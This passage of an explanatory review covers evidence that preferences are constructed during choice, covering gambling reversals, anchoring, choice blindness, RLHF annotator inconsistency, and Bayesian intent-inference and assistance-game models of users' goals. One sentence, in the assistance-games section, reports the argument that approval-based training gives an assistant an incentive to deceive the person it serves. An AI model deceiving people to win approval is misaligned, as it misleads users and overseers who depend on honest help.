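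If working with the AI only helps people express themselves, their descriptions should improve while their judgements stay about as stable as those of the group without the AI. If the group without the AI gave the same verdict on 90% of the toasts the second time, and the group with the AI on only 75%, the extra changes would suggest that using the AI had altered what people wanted.

As another check, independent readers could use each final description to predict the verdicts its writer gave before and after the hour. The predictions should be about equally accurate for both sets if the writer only got better at describing the same goal, but more accurate for the later set if the goal changed.

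To detect unformed goals, the researchers could ask participants for the first set of verdicts twice. Someone with no settled view of how sentimental a toast should be might accept a tearful one on Monday and reject it on Tuesday. If their verdicts became consistent after using the AI, this would suggest that they had formed a standard rather than replaced one.

Judging 40 toasts could help people decide what they want, so some participants should skip the first round. If they end up with the same preferences as the others, the first round probably had little effect. The toasts also need to be varied and to differ from the drafts people make with the AI, or the second round might only measure how familiar participants had become with certain phrases.

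Several studies include parts of this experiment. Pyae recorded people's intentions before they saw any output. In *Brickify* (2025), 12 designers described a reference image and then adjusted their description to match an altered version, so the researchers knew exactly how the goal had changed. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), Park, Kim and colleagues had 302 people rate their confidence in their own ability and their trust in the AI after every turn of an AI-assisted writing task. Confidence generally fell as trust rose. The study did not measure goals, but it shows that frequent measurement is practical with a large group. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) mentions research on dialogues that help writers return to the goals they stated at the start and check whether the text meets them.

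Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026), in *The Boundaries of Automation*, argue that in some tasks the target only becomes definite through interaction. They propose comparing a person's target at the start and end, but don't report having done so. Kim and colleagues tested their assistant with 75 people, but their aim was to find out whether it helped. No published study appears to have had people judge the same examples before and after using an AI, and compared them with a group that didn't use one.

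## Psychological evidence that preferences are made during choice

Psychologists have tested for decades whether people judge the same things the same way twice, mostly using bets, prices and photographs rather than writing. They typically ask for the same preference in two different ways. Someone consulting a settled preference should give matching answers. If the answers differ in the direction the researchers predicted, the way of asking probably helped to produce them.

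A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms when asked or shown options, rather than recalling it from memory. The psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence in a 1995 article, *The Construction of Preference*. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues explain in *Position* (2026) that Slovic thought people don't have a complete ranking of everything they might be offered. They build the part they need on the spot, from whichever considerations seem relevant. On this view, people can still have many settled preferences, such as for $20 over $10.

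### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

The best-known evidence comes from pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average. The safe bet pays 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and the long shot pays 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. We can find out which one somebody prefers by asking which they would rather play, or by telling them they own a ticket for each bet and asking for the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket. A person who would rather play the safe bet should want more money for it than for the long shot.

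In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 male undergraduates pairs of bets, each made up of a safe bet and a long shot. The students chose one bet from each pair, did other work for about an hour, and then priced the bets one at a time. They chose the safe bet about half the time, but in roughly 83% of those cases they later asked a higher price for the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they later priced the safe bet higher only about 6% of the time. The students also rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and they rated the choices they later contradicted just as high as the others, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

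Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the pattern to the way people set prices. Because a price is a sum of money, the seller starts from the amount to be won, $16, and lowers it too little to allow for the poor odds. The safe bet's $4 needs hardly any lowering. Choosing has no such starting point, and people can compare the two bets' odds directly. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible win affected only students' prices, and the size of the possible loss affected only their choices. Reversals were less common in this experiment because students gave the highest price they would pay, which discouraged very high figures.

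Simple carelessness would have produced a different pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what would happen if each student had one true preference and sometimes reported it wrongly. In the version of this model closest to their data, the two kinds of mismatch would be equally common, but in the data one was far more common than the other. They also tested 14 students individually, with real payouts. Each student made every choice and set every price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the last round. Eleven still reversed at least once in the predicted direction.

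The researchers then tried to persuade these 11 students to change their answers. One student, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, had chosen the safe bet all three times but priced it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Anyone who acted on those answers could buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, sell that for 400, and end up with no bet and 150 fewer points. Six of the 11 students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did after hearing how they could lose points in this way. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt.

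Many economists doubted the result because it contradicted standard theory. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott listed explanations that would have left the theory intact, including weak incentives, confusion and the experimenters being psychologists. They designed experiments to rule these out and expected the reversals to disappear, but the reversals persisted, and paying students according to their decisions did not make them less common. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found them among customers of a Las Vegas casino.

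A reversal proves that at least one of the two answers isn't a plain report of a settled preference, but not that both were made up on the spot. A student might prefer the safe bet but be bad at turning that preference into a price. One student gave a different explanation, saying the long shot's worth changed when it was priced alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

### Consistent prices from an arbitrary start

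A person's answers can also be consistent with each other even when they depend on something irrelevant. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average shop price of about $70. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase.

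Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students priced the keyboard above a trackball, and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one. The students could rank the products but apparently didn't know how much each was worth to them.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices rather than a single figure. Suppose a shopper would consider anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. The shopper could answer yes or no when asked to buy the ordinary wine at $25, and happens to say yes. From then on, the shopper has to value the rare wine at more than $25. Later answers fit the first one, so an observer sees orderly prices and mistakes them for stable values.

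To test whether the students had simply known too little about the products, the researchers used an experience that people could sample in full, a 30-second, high-pitched scream played through headphones. They asked some of the 132 participants whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and mentioned no figure to the rest. Over nine rounds, everyone then named the payment they would need to hear noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. The 50-cent group wanted about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 in the 10-cent group and 44 in the group that had heard no figure. Ariely and colleagues concluded that the effect persisted despite repeated experience of the noise. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, they later questioned whether people can always tell if a familiar experience is pleasant or unpleasant.

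The keyboard result is probably extreme. Psychologists call the influence of a starting number *anchoring*. *50 Years of Anchoring* combined 2,603 measurements of it and found a large effect overall. However, the published version, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, reports that the effect shrinks or disappears when the starting number is random or when people have incentives to answer well. Maniadis and co-authors combined 53 studies of buying and selling prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early reports and larger when the number wasn't random. Incentives made no clear difference in their analysis. So an irrelevant number can influence what people will pay, but we shouldn't expect it to triple the price.

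### Defending a choice one didn't make

People often don't know why they chose something, even when they have just chosen it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned its position, and they cited supposed differences between the stockings instead.

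In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected. According to Wu, people noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and often gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness*.

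Missing a swap doesn't prove that the person had no preference. To object, they would need to remember which face they chose, compare it with the one in their hand, and be willing to tell the experimenter about the mismatch. A person with a real but slight preference could fail at any of these steps. Wu also mentions recent work in which pupil responses suggested that people sometimes detected a swap without reporting it. People also notice more changes when the subject matters to them. In later experiments that reversed people's answers to moral and political questions, they caught between a third and a half of the changes as they happened.

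The later changes in people's preferences are stronger evidence that preferences are constructed. People who accepted a swapped face tended to favour that face in later choices, and people who accepted reversed political answers shifted how they intended to vote. Memory failure can explain why someone overlooks a swap, but it doesn't by itself explain why they later like the swapped option more. People seem to infer what they like from what they believe they chose before.

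### Why the order of questions matters

These experiments show that preferences change, but they reveal less about the thought process involved. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed one detailed account, *query theory*, in 2007 to explain a well-known puzzle. Researchers give some people a coffee mug and ask what they would sell it for. They offer other people a choice between the same mug and various sums of money. Both groups are deciding whether to leave with a mug or with cash, yet the sellers typically value the mug at least twice as highly as the choosers do. The usual explanation is that people dislike losing something more than they like gaining it.

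Johnson and colleagues proposed that people value something by first breaking the problem into questions, or "queries", that they answer from memory, such as "What is good about having this mug?" and "What is good about having the money?" They take the questions one at a time, in an order that depends on their situation, with sellers starting with the mug and choosers with the money. The first question gets more answers because thinking of points on one side temporarily makes points on the other side harder to recall. People then settle on a value based on what they have recalled.

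To test this, the researchers had people list their thoughts while they decided. Sellers and choosers listed different thoughts in different orders, and the lists predicted how much they valued the mug. This alone is weak evidence, since people who like a mug will naturally think of its good points first. So the researchers also controlled the order. When they had sellers start with the points choosers normally think of first, and vice versa, the gap in prices disappeared. Changing the order also produced a similar gap between people who didn't own the mug.

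According to the theory, people recall the mug's good points rather than invent them during the experiment. They construct the overall verdict, which depends on how many points for and against the mug they happen to recall. The same could be true of an essay writer who has always valued both honesty and privacy but has never had to weigh one against the other in 800 words.

### Building a preference well

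If asking a question helps to create the answer, then *elicitation*, meaning any procedure for getting people to state or reveal what they want, can be done well or badly. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999), John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade proposed a "building code" for elicitation, by analogy with safety rules for buildings. Broadly, the person asking should help people consider all their main objectives and a sensible range of options, have them face the trade-offs openly, and check whether their answers stay consistent when the question changes. This takes far longer than asking "How much would you pay?", and Payne and colleagues accepted that the effort is only worthwhile for decisions of some importance.

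Preferences can also settle without so much help. Steve Hoeffler and Dan Ariely (1999) found that when people were new to an area, their preferences became more stable as they made choices, particularly choices with difficult trade-offs. This fits query theory reasonably well, because someone who has already weighed honesty against privacy can remember the conclusion next time instead of working it out again.

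The keyboard and noise experiments complicate this result because the students' preferences became consistent around an arbitrary starting point. A stable preference may be one that someone has thought through, or one that they formed early by accident and kept. Consistency tests can't distinguish the two unless researchers also vary the starting point.

### What happens when people rate AI outputs

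Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Paid annotators read two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns from these picks, so the method assumes that annotators have preferences it can learn.

Wu adapted the face experiment to this kind of work. Fifty people on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, each compared 20 pairs of replies taken from a public dataset. After some of the choices, participants had to justify their choice on a new page that displayed the selected reply. On four trials per person, the page displayed the rejected reply instead. Participants pointed out 18 of these 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

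In one case, a participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then showed the other explanation, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

But only 21% of the 200 justifications clearly drew on the swapped reply in this way. Another 34.5% matched the reply that the participant had originally chosen, which was no longer on the screen. These participants seem to have remembered what they liked and why, and either missed the swap or didn't mention it. A further 35.5% were too vague to trace to either reply ("Good response. I like it"). Participants also counted as noticing a swap only if they said that the displayed reply wasn't the one they had chosen; criticising it wasn't enough. In a questionnaire at the end, nine people who hadn't objected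 to any swap described what had happened. The 91% figure is therefore much stronger evidence that annotators rarely object than that they often had no preference.

Wu then tested how much wrong labels matter by training reward models on 160,800 human comparisons after deliberately reversing some of the labels. Reversing 16% of them halved the smaller model's margin, which is the average gap between the scores a reward model gives to the preferred and the rejected reply. Reversing about 33% halved the margin of a larger model. The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy, or how often it ranks a pair correctly, and this changed little. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%, so developers who looked only at accuracy could easily miss the problem.

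Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margin in quality between the two replies almost destroyed the signal, while reversing those on the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. This is a problem if, as seems likely, people are least sure of their preferences when the options are close.

In a final test, Wu had a language model write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and let the damaged reward models select the best. With half the labels reversed, their selections were no better than random, although the scores of those selections kept rising as the models chose from more replies. Neither result is surprising, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information, and the highest of 64 scores tends to beat the highest of two whatever the scores measure. The results at lower reversal rates are more informative.

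The two halves of the study are also not directly connected. Participants made their choices before the swap, and an ordinary annotation website would have stored those original choices, so their failure to object doesn't show that the stored labels were wrong. Wu also chose the percentages of reversed labels without estimating them from the participants. A more direct sign of a problem with the labels is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, though this may partly reflect genuine differences between people.

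### No attitude, a constructed preference, an artefact or the real thing

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out what an annotator's answer represents before combining it with other annotators' answers. They distinguish four things an answer might represent, and illustrate them with people who rated the same AI reply more than once on a 100-point scale.

An answer may express no attitude at all. One annotator rated an AI's friendly reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. People have little reason to prefer one such greeting to another, but the task required a number. Survey researchers have known about this problem since the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave seemingly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

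An answer may express a preference that the person constructed while answering. One annotator rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the rating probably depended on which interpretation came to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues think such answers still contain some information. If someone picks one reply over another in 75% of contexts, it is fair to say that they weakly prefer it.

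A third possibility is a measurement artefact, caused by the task or by how the annotator carried it out. One person gave a score of 47, and later 1, to a reply that merely repeated the prompt, presumably because they had not read it properly the first time. Artefacts can also be consistent. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may apply that meaning reliably, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values.

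Finally, the answer may express a genuine preference. Such a preference should stay much the same over time and across different wordings of the question, fit the person's related views, and predict their behavior.

The first two categories resemble two of the reasons a prompt can be vague. An annotator with no attitude to a greeting is like the layout tester, who answers only because someone asked. An annotator who constructs a view of the Kanye reply is more like the essay writer, although the annotator has only a few seconds and nothing at stake.

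Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 57% as no attitude, 32% as constructed, 9% as artefacts and 2% (a single case) as a genuine but not yet settled preference. These percentages cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't measure how common each category is among ratings in general. The researchers also assigned the categories partly by judging the content, so it is unsurprising that they classed ratings of greetings as "no attitude".

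They also examined a second dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Some of the prompts came in pairs that the researchers considered equivalent. Annotators rated the two prompts within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a more technically phrased request for much the same thing. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

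The flips happened because inconsistent annotators were also more lenient. Annotators in the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. If inconsistency were random noise, it should not have pushed the ratings in one direction. The stricter verdicts aren't necessarily right, though. Someone who rates almost every prompt close to 100 will be very consistent without having thought about any of them, while someone who draws finer distinctions has more room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether removing or discounting inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

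The wording of the question can influence annotators as well. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid, losing a point per move and gaining points for coins and 50 for reaching its destination. People then compared pairs of routes by answering one of three questions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A route that picks up coins but heads away from the destination does well on the second question and badly on the third.

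Asking about immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift in people's choices towards the routes that had collected more points so far. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to direct attention to where the vehicle would end up did more to make people favour good decisions. Only nine or ten people were given each wording, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. Displaying relevant scores next to the routes, or training people to judge in a particular way, produced much clearer shifts.

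The players had all learned the same scoring rules beforehand, so the wording presumably changed which question they were answering rather than what they valued. Some preferences that look unstable may therefore be stable ones that people apply to different questions.

### From bets and ratings to an hour with an essay

Unlike the people in these experiments, someone working on their own essay knows the events they are writing about, will have to put their name to the result, and may read a dozen drafts. An annotator judges a stranger's conversation in about a minute and never sees it again. The annotator studies are therefore direct evidence about the data that developers use to train AI systems, but only indirect evidence about what users of those systems want.

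The effect of how people are asked probably does carry over to generative AI. In the betting experiments, real money and repeated reminders reduced carelessness but did not eliminate the reversals, so caring about the outcome is unlikely to be enough to prevent them. Users may also judge a draft differently depending on whether they see it alone or beside an alternative. Ariely and colleagues describe a study in which people judged two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who saw the candidates separately rated the first more highly, because a number of jobs is harder to judge by itself than a conviction. People who saw both preferred the second.

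A user could judge an essay draft in the same way. Read alone, the draft may seem good because it is easy to see that it is fluent and free of mistakes. The user may notice that it is evasive only when comparing it with a more candid one. Query theory also suggests that the assistant's follow-up question matters. Asking "What do you like about it?" should leave a user more favourable to a draft than asking "What would you change?", though this is extrapolated from experiments with mugs.

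Comparisons are also likely to be more reliable than scores. The business students had little idea what a keyboard was worth to them, but almost all of them ranked it above the trackball. Schön similarly observed that designers can tell whether a change makes a drawing better or worse even if they can't state their standard. An assistant would probably learn more from asking which of two drafts is closer to what the user wants than from asking for a score out of ten.

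Anchoring on numbers should matter most for the numerical parts of a goal, such as the length of a speech or the budget for a kitchen. It should matter less for tone, which has no obvious numerical scale. A first draft might still influence the tone a user wants in some other way, but the experiments with prices can't show that.

Choice blindness seems the least likely to transfer to a whole essay. A person who has spent an hour on a piece about their father would notice if someone replaced it with a different one, but they might miss changes to single sentences. When a user asks for a warmer ending and the system also alters the second paragraph, the user may think they had already approved the altered paragraph. The people in Zheng and colleagues' experiment who accepted faulty replies after answering clarifying questions made a similar oversight.

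The stocking experiment may be the most relevant to how people work out what they want. A user who rejects a draft has to say why, and people readily give reasons that sound right. "It's too formal" may be a guess of this kind. But unlike the shoppers, who had no way to find out that they were wrong about the stockings, the user can test the guess by asking for a less formal draft and seeing whether they like it better.

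## How intent-inference models work and why they need a target

A user who calls a draft too formal has given the assistant a clue about what they want. Many systems turn clues like this into an estimate of the user's goal, and most of them follow the same recipe. It starts with a set of goals the user might have and a *prior*, which is the probability of each goal before the user has responded to anything. It also needs a response model, which gives the probability that a user with a particular goal would say or choose a particular thing. Bayes' rule combines them:

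P(goal | response) = P(response | goal) × P(goal) / P(response)

The vertical bar means "given". P(response) is the sum of P(response | goal) × P(goal) over every goal in the set. Dividing by it makes the probabilities of the goals add up to 1.

Suppose an assistant assumes that a user is equally likely to want an intimate or a distant tone for a personal essay. It shows the user a draft in each tone and assumes they have a 0.8 probability of picking the one that fits their goal. If the user picks the intimate draft, the probability that they want an intimate essay becomes 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

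This calculation uses a response probability for each goal in the set, but it has none for a user who doesn't have a goal yet. Most of the more elaborate systems also lack one.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that observers explain a person's behaviour by working out how likely it would be under each possible goal and then applying Bayes' rule. If a woman walking down the street suddenly turned and ran the other way, observers would use this method to judge whether she had changed her mind, had finished an errand or was just moving erratically.

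Their response model assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually take the action that serves their goal best but sometimes don't:

P(action | goal) is proportional to exp(β × value of the action for that goal)

The number β controls the noise. If β is zero, every action is equally likely whatever the goal, and when β is large, the person almost always takes the best action.

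In one experiment, 16 people watched dots move through mazes that each contained three marked destinations. The animation paused at various points, and people rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each destination. The ratings changed much as the formula predicted. People were unsure while a path led equally directly to two destinations, and became confident once it turned towards one.

These results support the formula as a description of how people interpret behaviour, but they can't show that the behaviour always has a goal. The researchers told participants that each dot was an alien moving towards a goal, and chose a destination for every path.

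In the simplest version of the model, each agent pursues one fixed goal, so only a low β can explain a detour. An essay writer who picks an intimate draft and then a distant one, to find out what each is like, would look like someone who knows what they want but keeps choosing badly.

### Inferring scores from comparisons

Reward models don't use a list of goals. They give each output a score, r, and developers usually connect the scores to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s:

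P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. These probabilities come from the formula for noisily rational action, applied to two options with β set to 1. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

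In the choice-blindness study, Wu explains that the formula treats a choice as a noisy measurement of a hidden difference in quality. Wu adds that developers assume in practice that the scores would be the same across annotators, wordings and contexts, so that one judgement per pair is enough. Ghafouri and colleagues think the approach is reasonable if annotators understand the question in the same way, have stable views, and can express them through the task. They expect many comparisons between a clearly good reply and a clearly bad one to meet these conditions.

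Problems start when an annotator has no clear preference between two replies and picks one at random. If the annotator did this hundreds of times for the same pair, the estimated scores would become nearly equal. But with only one choice per pair, the data contain only one winner, and training raises that reply's score.

### Assistance games

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working together for the person's benefit when only the person knows what would benefit them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the standard definition. The game starts with a randomly chosen state of the world and a randomly chosen θ, a number or list of numbers that determines how much reward each outcome brings. Only the person sees θ. Both then act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, so the machine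 does well only if the person does.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. The reward is θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples, with θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items while the machine watches. The machine then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

A person with θ = 0.51 only slightly prefers paperclips to staples. Making two paperclips earns them 1.02, but a machine that inferred a strong preference from this would then make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, they earn 1.00, and a machine that infers the weak preference makes 50 of each, worth 50. Giving up 0.02 at the start gains them 4.1 later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that people in these games should sometimes teach the machine rather than do what would be best if they were alone.

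However, someone who hasn't decided which item they need might also make one of each. The machine would infer that they value the two about equally and make 50 of each, though the person may soon discover that they need only staples.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the machine can play optimally by tracking only the current state and the probabilities it assigns to possible values of θ. This makes the games much easier to solve. It also means the record of what the person tried matters only for what it implies about θ.

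In later assistance games, the goal is still hidden from the assistant. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant helps a person build a structure in the video game Minecraft without being told what the structure is. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a robot and a person stack blocks into one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. *AssistanceZero* presents such games as a possible replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback. It argues that they remove the assistant's incentive to deceive, because its success depends on the person's true reward rather than on their approval. The games have this advantage only if the person has a true reward.

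### Choosing a question by information gain

An assistant with probabilities for several goals can use them to decide what to ask. A common method is to choose the question with the highest *expected information gain*:

expected gain = uncertainty about the goal now − average uncertainty after the answer

The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. For two goals, it is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. A question about the essay's tone should reduce the entropy by 0.28 bits, from 1 to 0.72, if the user's answer has a 0.8 probability of matching their goal. A question about the font would not reduce it if users would answer the same way whichever tone they want.

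*CLAIM* (2026) applies this idea to ambiguous questions. Several language models generate possible answers. The system groups answers with the same meaning and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. It then simulates a user's reply to each clarifying question, generates the answers again, and selects the question that narrows the answers down the most.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to ask such questions during simulated customer service for a shop. The model earned a reward when a question and its answer made the customer's true goal, which was stored in the benchmark, more probable. The simulated customer had to avoid revealing its goal in response to vague questions, because otherwise the model could earn rewards without learning to ask good ones. The researchers then tested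 the model with five AI agents on new shop tasks and on airline tasks, a domain it hadn't seen in training. The model raised the success rate by 3.7% on average and added only 0.3 steps per task.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* points out that a question can reduce uncertainty without improving the result. Its system, REVOIR, asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user. On household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

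REVOIR can also act first and wait to be corrected, which is closer to how people use drafts to work out what they want. But its simulated user's intent is fixed before the conversation begins, so every answer and correction reflects that intent.

### CollabLLM and the hidden document

Instead of calculating probabilities for goals during a conversation, developers can train an assistant on simulated users and let it learn how to find out what they want. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, started from the observation that ordinary training rewards a model for its next reply, which discourages it from asking a question that would only pay off later. (This is a different Wu from the author of the choice-blindness study.)

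Their method scores a reply by its effect on the rest of the conversation. A *user simulator*, a program that plays the user, continues the conversation several times from that reply. The reply's reward is the average score of these continuations:

reward for a reply = average of R(whole conversation | g)

Here g is the user's goal. The score R is higher when the final output matches a reference answer for g and when another language model rates the conversation as engaging. It is lower when the conversation is long.

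For the writing task, the researchers gave the simulator 100 published articles, one at a time, each serving as a "Goal Document" that showed what the user would find satisfactory. The simulator's instructions also had space for a complete description of the user's intent. The researchers told the simulator to be vague at first to save effort, for example by asking for an essay on climate change when the goal was 500 words on the last decade, with references. The simulated user's goal is therefore deliberately underexpressed, in the sense used earlier.

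CollabLLM scored 18.5% higher than the best alternative, averaged over writing, coding and mathematics tasks. The writing score measured how much the wording overlapped with the hidden article. Such a score can't be calculated for someone who doesn't yet know what their essay should be like.

Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with 201 people, who wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements. Users were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than in the comparison. But before the conversation, each person had to answer at least six planning questions about their topic, such as who the detective in their story was and what the character's flaws were. The researchers wanted participants to start with a rough idea, but the questions probably gave many of them more than that. Even so, one participant praised the assistant for "making you think of things you never thought of",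 so the assistant's questions may have helped some people form goals as well as express them.

Designers have a practical reason to include a target, since without one it is hard to say what the system should learn. Deng and colleagues needed the customer's true goal to calculate the reward, and Wu and colleagues needed a reference answer to tell a good conversation from a bad one.

### What happens when the user is tossing a coin

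The earlier example of an assistant choosing between an intimate and a distant tone also shows what happens without a target. The assistant starts at even odds and assumes that each choice the user makes between two drafts fits the user's goal with probability 0.8. This time, the user has no view about tone, so each choice is effectively a coin toss.

After three choices, the split must be either 2–1 or 3–0. If the user picked two intimate drafts and one distant draft, the probability of an intimate goal is

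(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8

If all three picks were intimate, the probability that the user wants an intimate draft is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) = 0.985. The same calculation applies to distant drafts. So if the user chooses by coin toss three times, the assistant always assigns a probability of at least 80% to a goal the user doesn't have, and one time in four it assigns 98.5%.

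The error occurs because the probabilities must add up to 1. Anything that makes an intimate goal less likely must make a distant one more likely, because the set contains no other goals. A choice would leave the probabilities unchanged only if both kinds of user were equally likely to make it, and the response model rules this out.

More data don't reliably help, because the assistant's estimate depends on the gap between the number of intimate and distant choices, and that gap tends to widen as people toss more coins. Each extra choice in the gap multiplies the odds of the leading tone by four. After 25 tosses, the assistant assigns at least 98.5% probability to one tone about 69% of the time.

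A designer could make the assistant more cautious by assuming that each choice fits the user's goal with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8. After three choices out of three that fit the same goal, the assistant would then assign that goal a probability of only 77%. But it would also learn more slowly from the newsletter writer, who wants a jokey tone and picks the jokey draft every time.

Early certainty can also lead the assistant to stop asking about tone. At 98.5%, only 0.11 bits of uncertainty remain, so another question about tone can provide at most that much information. An assistant that selects questions by information gain will ask about other details or write the essay. The user then stops seeing alternatives just when these could have helped them work out what they want.

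Open questions fail in a different way. If the assistant asks which tone the user wants, the response model predicts a clear answer from either kind of user, so the question appears to offer up to one bit of information. But the essay writer replies "not sure". If the response model treats this reply as equally unlikely from both kinds of user, the probabilities stay at 50–50, and the question still appears just as informative.

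Other things being equal, an assistant that seeks information will ask about whatever is most uncertain. Undecided users give few clues about the details they haven't settled, so the assistant is especially likely to ask about those. Kim and colleagues found that CollabLLM did slightly worse than its base model when simulated users had unformed goals, because it mostly asked questions the users couldn't answer.

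### The first draft wins

Undecided people may not choose at random. The shoppers who compared identical stockings, for example, favoured the pair on the right. Suppose our user prefers whichever draft they read first. If the assistant shows the intimate draft first three times, the user picks it each time, and the assistant assigns a 98.5% probability to the user wanting an intimate essay. If it shows the same user the distant draft first each time, it assigns that probability to their wanting a distant essay.

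Putting the most likely draft first makes the mistake permanent in this case. After the user's first pick, the assistant rates that draft's tone as more likely and puts it first next time, and the user picks it again.

Randomizing the order of the drafts would make this user's choices look like coin tosses again. A better solution is to show the same two drafts in both orders. Picking the intimate draft both times is some evidence of a preference about tone, but picking whichever draft comes first shows only an effect of order. The response model could then include position as a cause of choices. This works for influences that the designer thinks to include, but drafts also differ in length, polish and many other ways that might sway someone who has no view about tone.

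### Repairs within the same framework

Defenders of these models can reply that the coin-toss assistant is needlessly crude. Bayes' rule doesn't require two fixed goals, and designers can change the other parts of the model too.

One change is to add more goals to the set of possible goals. The essay writer eventually wanted something personally revealing but emotionally restrained, which doesn't quite fit either "intimate" or "distant". REVOIR has a language model propose possible intents as the conversation develops, score how well each fits what the user has said, and drop some of them. This helps when the right goal was missing from the original set. It doesn't help a user who has no goal, because each proposal is still a complete intent and the user's random choices will still fit some proposals better than others.

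The designer can also add "undecided" to the set. Suppose an undecided user picks each draft half the time, and the assistant starts with equal probabilities for intimate, distant and undecided. After a 2–1 split, it assigns a probability of 45% to the leading tone and 44% to undecided. After 25 choices that split 13–12, it assigns 99% to undecided. The original assistant would assign 80% to the leading tone in both cases.

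This mostly fixes the false certainty, and it gives the assistant a reason to show contrasting drafts rather than ask again about tone. Baker and colleagues were working on a similar model for moving objects, one that infers both whether an object is pursuing a goal and which goal it might be.

But the layout tester, who would accept any tone, also picks at random. To tell the tester apart from the essay writer, the assistant would also have to let users reject both drafts. The undecided state doesn't solve the problem of order either. If the user picks the first draft three times and it is always the intimate one, the assistant still assigns a 79% probability to an intimate goal.

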